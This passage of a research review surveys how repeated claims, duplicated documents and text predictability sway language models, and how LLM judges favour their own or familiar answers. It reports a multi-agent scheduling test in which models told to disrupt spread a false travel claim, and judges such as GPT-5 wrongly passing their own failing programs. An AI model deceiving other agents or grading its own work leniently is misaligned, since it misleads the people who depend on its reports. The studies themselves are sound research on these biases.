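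Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that this works assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions, so the language model corrects typos as often when it adds a starting vowel as when it removes one. It also assumes that these changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the answer has the feature under study.

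The assumption about direction is doubtful for length, because shortening an answer can remove facts and lengthening it again can add different ones. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used RATE to make their pairs, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day. Researchers who rewrite twice therefore still need to check that the pairs match.

For each feature, three people also chose between the answers in 100 pairs, which provides a baseline for judging the models' choices. The *skew rate* is how often a model prefers the answer with more of the feature. The *miscalibration rate* is how often the model's choice differs from the majority of the three people.

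Both measures are useful because a model and the human majority can have equal skew but disagree on individual pairs. If each prefers the list in 80% of pairs, they could disagree on up to 40% of them. Neither measure shows which answer is more accurate, so a study of truth judgments also needs answers that researchers have checked for correctness.

### Pitfalls specific to models

A model may have seen a statement in training even if the experiment treats it as new. The 100 statements that Bouleimen and colleagues took from Griffin and colleagues were not available online, but some express familiar facts, such as that magnets have a north and a south pole. Testing the same statement with and without exposure removes much of this problem, unless the model is already certain about the statement. Statements about invented people and places are safer, because the training data cannot contain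 facts about them. Public tests such as RM-Bench carry a similar risk, since developers may have trained newer models on the test questions.

The order of the options can also affect an answer. A judge that tends to pick the first answer will seem to prefer polished answers if the polished one is always first. Researchers should therefore present every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes. For truth judgments, they can alternate between asking "true or false?" and "false or true?".

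Repeating a prompt may add almost no information. Bouleimen and colleagues ran every version of their experiment three times, and the ratings barely changed, even at a setting meant to vary the models' output. Treating the three runs as independent would shrink the standard error by a factor of about 1.7 without adding evidence. Their 336,000 ratings come from only four models and 100 statements, so new statements would add more information than further runs.

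The number of statements matters especially when researchers want to know who is most susceptible to repetition. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, give a formula for the reliability of each person's measured effect, meaning how well it would match the result of repeating the experiment:

reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

L is the number of statements each person judges in each condition (new or repeated), and γ is the size of real differences between people relative to the random variation in their ratings. If γ is 0.3, reliability is only 0.42 when L is 16, but 0.82 when L is 100. Testing more people does not increase reliability and can make researchers more confident in a misleading correlation. Researchers who rank language models by susceptibility to repetition should also test each model on many statements.

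The surrounding text can affect a model's rating as much as the statement itself. In Bouleimen and colleagues' analysis, differences between feeds explained 25.3% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements explained 24.3%. Repetition, the choice of model and the quality being rated together explained only 6.4%. Researchers who use a single feed could easily mistake the influence of the other posts for an effect of repetition. The model's earlier ratings also stay in the conversation and may influence later ones, so researchers should randomise the order or use a fresh copy of the conversation for each rating.

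Some models do not follow the instructions. Bouleimen and colleagues dropped three models after a pilot, two because they kept commenting on posts or gave answers that were hard to process, and one because its answers were too long. In the main experiment they discarded 155 ratings, 151 of them from GPT-5-nano, mostly for two statements. These were too few to affect the averages much, but a model that often refuses to rate absurd claims could seem more trusting or more sceptical than it is. Researchers should report missing answers separately for true and false statements, and for new and repeated ones.

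## Repeated statements and documents in a language model's context

Repeating a claim in a prompt makes some language models more likely to accept it and hardly affects others. Some researchers have measured this by having models rate how true claims are, as psychologists do with people. Others have put repeated documents in the prompt and recorded which answer the model gave. The document experiments include larger models and are closer to how people use chatbots. However, they make it harder to tell whether a model has made an error or responded reasonably to agreement among the documents.

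### The first test, on GPT-3

Griffin and colleagues compared 1,000 adults living in the UK with 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired.

Repeating a statement that started in the middle of the six-point scale raised its truth rating by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3 ran from 0.22 to 0.95, so its effect was not clearly larger. Repetition raised only truth ratings, so it did not simply make GPT-3 choose higher numbers.

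These figures exclude statements that participants had rated for truth when they first saw them. For those statements, the effect vanished in both people and GPT-3. This match is limited evidence that the two respond alike, because GPT-3's second prompt listed its earlier ratings, and a model that copied them would also show no change.

The effect was fairly consistent across statements in people but varied more in GPT-3. Griffin and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and say they cannot be fully confident that another team's statements would give the same result.

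They consider several explanations. A statement that appeared earlier in the prompt might leave a trace in the model's internal activity, and training might have linked such traces to the word "true", which would be a kind of fluency. The model might instead be imitating people. If people in the training data often accept statements they have heard before, a model that predicts their words well will show the same pattern. The model might also have learned a link that is not in the data. The experiment shows only that GPT-3 and people responded in a similar way, not which explanation is correct.

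### Four newer models

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four small models with their simulated news feeds. The table shows how much higher each model rated statements that had appeared in all five feeds than statements it had not seen, on a seven-point scale. The number before the "B" in a model's name is how many billion weights it has.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
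| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

A one-point rise is a sixth of the scale's range, about twice the average rise that Lesche and Stump found in people, although most human experiments repeat a statement fewer than five times. The effect on truth ratings was small in Llama, and GPT-5-nano showed none.

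Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, but both interpretations are uncertain.

Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose by more than half a point. Truth ratings may have risen more than importance ratings partly because they started lower. Gemma raised its ratings less for statements that it already rated highly, and the published figures imply that new statements averaged about 3.8 for truth and 4.5 for importance. For a statement rated 4 on both scales, the predicted rises were 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance when the model's output was set to be more random, and 0.92 and 0.82 when it was set to be less random. By this measure, repetition raised Gemma's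 truth ratings barely more than its importance ratings.

Qwen's ratings rose by between 0.38 and 1.18 points, but a general effect of familiarity would be expected to raise them more evenly. None of the four scales measured liking, which is necessary to test for a mere-exposure effect.

Even a clear rise in truth ratings would not prove an error here. The prompt told each model to act as a Twitter/X user, so the model might have raised its rating because a human user would. Each model also had to reshare or comment on at least one post in each feed. These reactions stayed in the conversation, so sharing a claim could raise its rating separately from seeing it. In the published sample conversation, the model reshares the repeated claim that a few women see more colours than other people, and later rates it "possibly true".

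The researchers classed 65 of the 100 statements as false, 25 as true and ten as matters of opinion. Their analysis does not compare the true and false statements, so it cannot show whether repetition made any model worse at telling them apart.

### The lack of rating experiments on large models

Bouleimen and colleagues chose these four small models because small models are fast enough for simulations with many users. The researchers suggest that safety training may suppress human-like biases in larger commercial models. The model they dropped after the pilot because of its long answers was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

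Studies of related questions have had mixed results. Fastowski and Kasneci found in 2024 that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were robust to false information repeated in a prompt. Geng and colleagues found in 2025 that 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted after ten rounds of discussion, but discussion adds new arguments as well as repetition.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini along with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about ten times as large as the models above. They list illusory truth among the biases they cover, but they measured that group of biases by changing the order of two options, not by repeating statements. Changing the order altered between 30% and 66% of the models' choices.

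No one seems to have run a rating experiment on large, current models yet. Researchers have instead tested larger models by repeating evidence in the prompt and examining the answers.

### How much a repeated report should count

A model can be right to give weight to agreement. Unchecked copies add no evidence, as the earlier calculation showed, but many repeated reports are partly independent. For example, two journalists may interview the same witness and each mishear a different part of the story.

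Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which the right amount of confidence is known exactly. A hidden fact is either 0 or 1. Each of two sources has a version of the fact, which may be wrong, and issues three reports, which may contain further errors. Each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers vary the correlation between reports from the same source, from 0 (they err independently) to 1 (they are always identical).

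This correlation determines how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The last column gives the resulting probability for someone who starts at 50% and hears only from that source.

| Correlation between reports | Value in independent reports | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these problems to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. The published figures imply that, when the reports were independent, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answers without help. An instruction to count each source only once made them less accurate, because they followed it in all 744 problems of this kind and so ignored real evidence.

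When the reports from each source were always identical, the same instruction brought Haiku 5.5 closer to the right answer, which suggests that it had been treating the copies as extra evidence. The problems are artificial, and ordinary prompts rarely say how closely reports depend on each other. But the results show that some current models can weigh repeated reports correctly when the prompt includes that information, and that ignoring every repeat would also be an error.

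### Repeating a single sentence

A sentence repeated word for word in the same prompt is an easier case, because the second copy cannot add new evidence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, tested how repeating a sentence this way affects six models.

The researchers first asked each model a question without giving it any evidence. If the model answered, for example, that a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, they wrote a sentence saying the season had 15. They put this sentence in the prompt and let the model choose between its original answer, the new one and "uncertain". The table shows how often four of the models chose the new answer on a widely used set of general-knowledge questions.

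| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 48% | 56% | 75% | 97% |
| The same sentence twice | 78% | 84% | 77% | 97% |
| The same sentence three times | 81% | 88% | 73% | 97% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 87% | 93% | 87% | 99% |
| Three sentences with added detail | 59% | 71% | 84% | 98% |

The second copy had a large effect on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and the third added little. Repetition could barely affect Llama 2, because it nearly always accepted the new answer after one sentence. Paraphrases worked better than exact copies in all four models. For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, even exact copies worked better than new details, although the researchers tested the detailed version on slightly fewer questions.

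Repetition affected GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 differently. GPT-4 kept its original answer half the time after one copy of the sentence and 17% of the time after three. Claude 3.5 almost never kept its original answer, but it chose "uncertain" for 42% of the questions after one copy and 12% after three.

A model that accepts a claim because the prompt contains it twice seems to be making an error, though the task leaves some doubt. The model has to work out whether the user wants an answer from the supplied text or from general knowledge, and a user who repeats a sentence may be stressing that the answer should come from the text. Li and colleagues treat following the text as desirable. A prompt that asked only what is true would be a better test.

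They also found that contrary evidence changed fewer answers when a model's memory was strong. They measured memory strength by how consistently the model answered seven wordings of each question. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) similarly reports that some answers did not change however many times the prompt repeated the same bare assertion. Other answers changed almost immediately, or only after many copies.

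One reason may be that models differ in the probability they assign to a claim before they see any evidence for it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models and found that a proposed answer was more persuasive if the model already gave it a higher probability. For example, if a faulty calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 instead of 127, a model that tends to make the same mistake is more likely to accept it.

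Kawada and Kellis also found that the combined effect of successive pieces of evidence was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which fits the small gain from a third copy. Models did not reliably avoid errors they could spot. In one set of logic problems, models that rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. This resembles the knowledge neglect that Fazio and colleagues found in people.

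### Paraphrases and separate documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Search results often repeat one another, so if repetition influences the model, it could affect ordinary answers.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that support one side or the other. When four models were given all the documents for a question, they changed between 10% and 22% of their original answers.

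In the main experiment on repetition, Naphade added up to ten documents that all opposed the model's original answer, and recorded whether the answer changed. In one condition the documents were distinct, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document, which another language model had written. The results are averages over 200 questions.

| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
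|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did in every model, but it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases to change an answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective when the prompt contained only one or two texts, and paraphrases became more effective than distinct documents as the number grew.

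The averages in the last two columns also cover different questions, because each includes only the questions on which the answer changed. The answers that only paraphrases changed were probably the most resistant, which would raise the average number of paraphrases needed.

Naphade concludes that the models confuse repetition with consensus. The prompts numbered the documents but did not name their sources, so only the similar content indicated that the paraphrases came from one source. Treating them as several people who agree would be careless but partly defensible. Giving them *more* weight than separate documents is harder to defend, because separate documents also support the answer and offer new arguments.

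The experiment does not firmly establish that the models did so. The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, so many questions may not have had ten distinct documents to add, whereas a language model can write any number of paraphrases. The distinct documents were extracts from web pages, and some were poor evidence. One extract that is supposed to be an argument against the economic benefits of diamond mining is an entry from a reading list. A gap of six or seven points on 200 questions could also arise by chance in any one model, although all four gaps are in the same direction.

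The preference for paraphrases weakened when the prompt began with one document on each side. Llama-3.1-70B then responded less to further paraphrases than to further distinct documents. In smaller models, paraphrases sometimes still had the stronger effect.

Asking the models to reason step by step shifted the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because Naphade asked for it only after the model had answered, with the first answer still in the conversation. Models were also poor at identifying what had influenced them. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, it named the right one for only 26% of the questions.

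### Repetition against more credible sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated repetition from agreement more cleanly. They gave 13 models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in only one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

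The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources. When each version appeared once, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then gave a government agency's version once and strengthened a social media user's version in one of three ways. They measured how much each change shifted the probability of the models' answers from its level when each version appeared once.

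| Support for the social media version | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |

All 13 models favoured the social media version when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the government's version. If the models had responded to the number of sources, their preference should have changed about as much when two users shared a table as when each had a separate copy, and hardly at all when one user's table appeared twice.

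This experiment gives the clearest sign of an error among those on repeated evidence. The two copies had the same contents and the same username, so it was clear from the prompt that the second added nothing. People made a similar mistake in Pillai and Fazio's experiments with news headlines.

Most models also favoured a repeated table with no named source over a single table from a named source, reversing their usual preference for attributed information. The effect of repetition was stronger still when neither table had a named source. These results are less clearly errors, because two tables without named sources could have come from different places.

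The models had to pick one of two answers without reasoning first. Neither answer was more plausible than the other, so little besides repetition and the source could influence the choice. Schuster and colleagues note that other ways of asking could give different results. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced its effect but did not remove it.

A similar problem can arise when several AI systems work together. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a test in which language models scheduled meetings through a shared message board. Some of the models, instructed to disrupt the task, falsely claimed that one participant would be travelling all week.

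The researchers took 220 cases in which a model had accepted this claim and asked the model again. With the whole conversation in the prompt, 58% of the answers were still false. This fell to 2% when they removed a selected set of messages containing the claim. Removing only the most important message left 50% of the answers false, because other messages made the same claim.

This shows that repetition can make a false claim hard to remove from a conversation, but not that the models counted the repeats as extra evidence. A model that would have believed a single message could give the same answers, since at least one message still made the claim. If several participants had reported the trip, believing them could also have been reasonable.

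### Copies of a document that contains the right answer

In all these experiments, repetition supported one answer against another. Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues (2026) tested in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* whether repetition helps when every document supports the correct answer. They used 1,900 questions about fictional events, of which the models answered at most 4% correctly without documents.

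Each prompt contained up to five copies of one document, up to five paraphrases of it, or up to five documents from different genres (news, social media, company documents, encyclopedia entries and blogs). The researchers checked that GPT-4o could find the answer in each original document by itself. The table's last column comes from a separate comparison of genres, whose 551 questions only partly overlap with the main set.

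| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres | One encyclopedia entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% | 82.4% |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference. The smallest model gained a few points from paraphrases, and Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse with five copies than with one. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) also tested adding a second copy of a retrieved document. According to Ross and colleagues, the extra copy changed which documents the model credited but not how often its answers were correct.

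These results are consistent with the experiments on conflicting answers. When a prompt contains two competing answers, a second copy of one can lead the model to choose it. Ross and colleagues' experiment had no competing answer, and a model that failed to find the answer in one document usually failed to find it in five copies. The experiment therefore shows that copies do little to help a model find facts, but it could not have detected a bias towards repeated claims.

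Documents from different genres helped every model. Ross and colleagues attribute this to diversity itself. To test whether the gain came instead from added documents stating the answer more explicitly, they selected 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's exact wording or a close match. On these, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres, but only to 42.9% with five copies.

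Much of the benefit of diversity may simply come from a better chance of including one clear document. Models found the answer much more often in encyclopedia entries than in social media posts, and every set of five genres included an encyclopedia entry. A single encyclopedia entry did almost as well as all five genres in the Llama models, and slightly better in Gemma (last column of the table). Researchers could test this explanation by comparing five genres with the clearest single document for the same question.

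## Text probability and training frequency as a machine counterpart of fluency

Language models may favour text to which they assign high probability, much as people favour text that is easy to read. If this perplexity hypothesis is right, a model's training data matters as well as its prompt. A model would assign high probability to a claim that appeared thousands of times in its training data, so it would be more likely to accept that claim.

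The hypothesis requires that a claim become more probable to the model when it is common in the training data, and that the model, when acting as a judge, give more probable text a better verdict. For this to be the same mistake that people make, the more probable text must also be no truer or better than the alternative.

### Training on contradictory answers

Training raises the probability of the text that comes next in the data, so the first premise is true almost by definition for exact wording. It is less obvious what a model learns when documents contradict one another. Krestnikov cites studies by Kandpal, Elazar and their colleagues that link models' factual accuracy to how often documents mention a fact. But common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how carefully people write about them.

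Krestnikov held frequency equal by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main set, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

Varied errors split their share of the probability, so Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every error that could have appeared for that problem. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50% of the two combined.

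When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a probability of 59.0%. The figure would have been 77.6% if the correct solution had been compared only with the one error in the training data, so most of the apparent preference for the truth arose because the errors were spread over different wrong solutions. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on this data, although the measure is biased against them.

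When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct solution 48.8%, and the small shortfall from 50% came mostly from the false solutions being shorter. Larger models showed the same contrast on a similar set of problems:

| Wrong solutions in the training data | Correct share, 474 million weights | Correct share, 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
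| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Random errors | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Errors that depend on one digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

In the last row, the wrong solution changed a product by an amount that depended on the final digit of one of the numbers, a pattern the models could learn. The models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the particular error found in the training data. The correct solution's share fell below 50% because the models also gave some probability to other errors of the same kind, perhaps because their arithmetic predictions were less certain.

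An earlier version of the paper attributed the advantage of correct solutions to compression. A model can store correct arithmetic as a rule but has to memorise random errors one by one, whereas a consistent false rule is as easy to store as the true one. The main evidence was that models preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs with one false rule and 79% with two. Krestnikov has since found that the correct solution's share of the probability was almost the same in both cases (47.9% and 47.8%), and no longer treats this experiment as evidence for compression.

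The remaining finding is that models give errors more probability relative to the truth when the errors are predictable. In an unexplained exception, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution left 55.6% of the probability on the correct one.

Frequency has a large effect when the errors are consistent. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A popular misconception, such as the one about the camel's hump, resembles a consistent false rule, and these experiments give no evidence that training alone would filter it out.

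These models were small and trained mostly on arithmetic, and Krestnikov measured which solution they assigned a higher probability, not which they rated as true. A larger model could learn that people often write that a camel's hump stores water and still answer "false" when asked if it does.

### Judges that prefer predictable answers

The idea that text probability affects verdicts comes largely from two papers that first appeared in 2024. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi and colleagues linked biased evaluation to likelihood, the probability a model assigns to a text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tried to explain self-preference, the tendency of LLM judges to favour their own answers.

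Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two different models. Eight models judged the same pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. They treat the difference, 52 percentage points, as the size of GPT-4's self-preference.

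This measure can indicate self-preference in a judge that has none. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, people pick the better answer 90% of the time, and the judge always picks the better answer. The judge will agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only half of the votes against it, because half of those votes are mistakes. Its self-preference score will be 0.49. The real data may have had a similar problem, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs used in the calculation.

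To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much the perplexity of the two answers differed for each judge. Four of the six open models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. For a given difference in perplexity, most judges treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same. Every judge also assigned lower perplexity to its own answers on average. The researchers therefore suggest that models favour their own answers because the text is more familiar to them.

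Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference. They also did not change the perplexity of any answer, so the predictable answers may have been better. Comparing the judges with people only partly controls for this, because people miss some errors. Wataoka and colleagues add that high-perplexity answers may concern subjects that the judge handles poorly. A low score could then come from that weakness, without any effect of ease of processing.

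### The same answers under different judges

Giving the same answers to different judges is a better way to control for quality. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 prompts and judge each other's answers. No model judged its own answers, but each family included models of two sizes, so judges could still favour answers from their own family.

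Judges from all four families favored answers from their own family. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. A simpler calculation, which compares how each judge treated different families, misleadingly made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi by almost nothing, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

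The judges also assigned much higher probability to answers from their own model family. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for these answers and −1.38 for the others, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. An answer's odds of support were about 35% higher if it came from the judge's family, and about 12% higher after the researchers adjusted for this difference in probability. The smaller effect was still statistically significant.

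Predictability therefore accompanies much of the family preference, but Awuni and colleagues do not conclude that it causes the preference. Similar training could lead two Llama models to write in the same style and to prefer it. Text in that style would then be predictable and highly rated even if predictability had no effect on the rating.

The measurements were also rough, because the researchers calculated probabilities from only the first 400 characters of each answer, and swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. They counted these cases as ties, which stopped order from favouring either family but hid any preference for one family in those pairs.

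### Self-preference at similar perplexity

A judge can prefer a familiar style without making any mistake about facts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) looked for self-preference in judgments that a computer could check, such as whether an answer contained no commas or whether a program passed a certain test.

The researchers measured how often the judge marked a requirement as met when the answer had failed it. They divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

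On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 38% of the tests they failed, but unrelated models' programs on only 1.9%, a ratio of about 20. Strong models may make subtler mistakes, which would explain part of the gap. But among programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

Pombal and colleagues could measure perplexity only for nine open models. For each judge, they divided all the answers into quarters by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. If perplexity explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 in the quarter with the lowest perplexity.

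In the lowest-perplexity quarter, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for following instructions, with a confidence interval that included 1 for the last. The medical ratio used a majority vote of five models in place of the correct verdict. Some self-preference remained in programming, very little in medicine and none in following instructions. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable results.

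This test is useful but not strict. A quarter of the answers is a broad group, and a judge's own answers probably have the lowest perplexities even within it, so some self-preference could remain even if perplexity were the only cause.

A judge's recognition of its own work is another possible cause. In programming, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to recognise. Recognition and predictability may overlap as explanations, since a judge might recognise its own work partly because the work is predictable.

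### Answers in different languages

If judges prefer predictable text, they should also prefer languages that are common in their training data. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. A judge might see the correct answer in English and a wrong one in Yoruba, or the reverse. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the language. When the question was in English, judges usually favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct.

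To test whether perplexity explained this, the researchers needed to measure it without penalising answers for unfamiliar phrasing. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style, then calculated perplexity only for the words that differed between the correct and incorrect answers.

For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge model, the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

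Knowing which language was used improved predictions of the judge's preference most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. This result fits poorly with the perplexity hypothesis, which should predict the judge's preference best for the languages the model has seen least.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the rewriting could make perplexity look less important than it is. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages, because a model may treat an English word as one token but split a Yoruba word into several. The later parts of a word can be easy to predict from the first, which can lower the perplexity of a Yoruba answer even if the model is poor at Yoruba.

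### Labels that name the judge as author

A judge's score can also change when the text stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of characters and events. The models then rated one another's selections on seven-point scales for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because all the models chose from the same sentences, the selections did not reflect any model's writing style.

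Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings, but mostly for reasons other than self-preference. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

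They then told each judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. Identical selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own. The actual source of the selection had no significant effect. In another experiment, with research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

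Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity cannot explain these results. The labels do show that verdicts can change for reasons other than the predictability of the text, although predictability could still matter in other cases. (A label might slightly change the probabilities of the words that follow it, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole effect.)

The test without labels is weaker evidence against the hypothesis because the researchers assumed that a model's own selections would be the most familiar to it, without measuring the perplexity of those selections. A model that tends to choose certain story elements may not predict a shuffled list of them any better.

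### How perplexity differs from ease of reading

Perplexity may also be a poor measure of fluency. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used "fluency" to mean how natural a text sounds and compared it with perplexity. They used several methods to make models write about a particular topic, then used one language model to score how natural the results sounded and another to measure their perplexity.

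Across 48 averages for different models and methods, perplexity had zero correlation with naturalness. A much simpler measure, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81.

Perplexity failed as a measure of writing quality, partly because repetitive text is easy to predict. One model that the researchers had pushed towards the topic of carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." After a few copies, the next one is almost certain, so the text has low perplexity even though it is badly written. Perplexity can also be high for natural English whose words are hard to predict, such as another model's comparison of rustling fabric to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

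Some of the methods that Macocco and colleagues tested tend to make models repeat themselves, so perplexity may be a better guide to naturalness in ordinary answers than in their tests. Naturalness also differs from processing fluency. A person would find the tenth copy of the carrot sentence dull but very easy to read, and repetition is the best-established way to raise people's truth ratings. Perplexity should therefore be low for repeated text if it is to serve as a machine counterpart of processing fluency.

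A more serious problem for studying truth is that perplexity averages over a whole text. Changing one word can make a long answer false while barely affecting its perplexity. Even a wrong word that is 20 times less probable than the right one raises the perplexity of a 300-token answer by only about 1%, provided the other probabilities stay the same. To see how a judge treats the false word, researchers would have to look at that word's probability separately.

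### How much of the hypothesis survives

Frequency in training strongly affects which answers a model assigns high probability. There is reasonable evidence that many judges favour probable text, and reward models tend to favour frequent words. But judges' preferences for their own answers, answers from related models and English did not consistently disappear when researchers accounted for perplexity. Predictability is probably one of several causes of these preferences.

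The premise that more probable text doesn't deserve its better verdict has the least support. When Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions, the larger ones gave those solutions at least 96% of the probability. Probability can be good evidence of truth when a model's training data is accurate, and a judge that relies on it will often be right. The judge makes an error like the human fluency error only if it still relies on probability when something irrelevant to truth, such as a familiar style, has raised it.

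Most of these studies also asked judges which answer was better, so they are only indirect evidence about truth ratings. Awuni and colleagues recommend an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Researchers could write two versions of a false claim, one more predictable to a Llama model and the other to a Qwen model. If each model rated the version that was more predictable to it as truer, a difference in quality could not explain both results.

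## Formatting, length and tone in the verdicts of human voters and LLM judges

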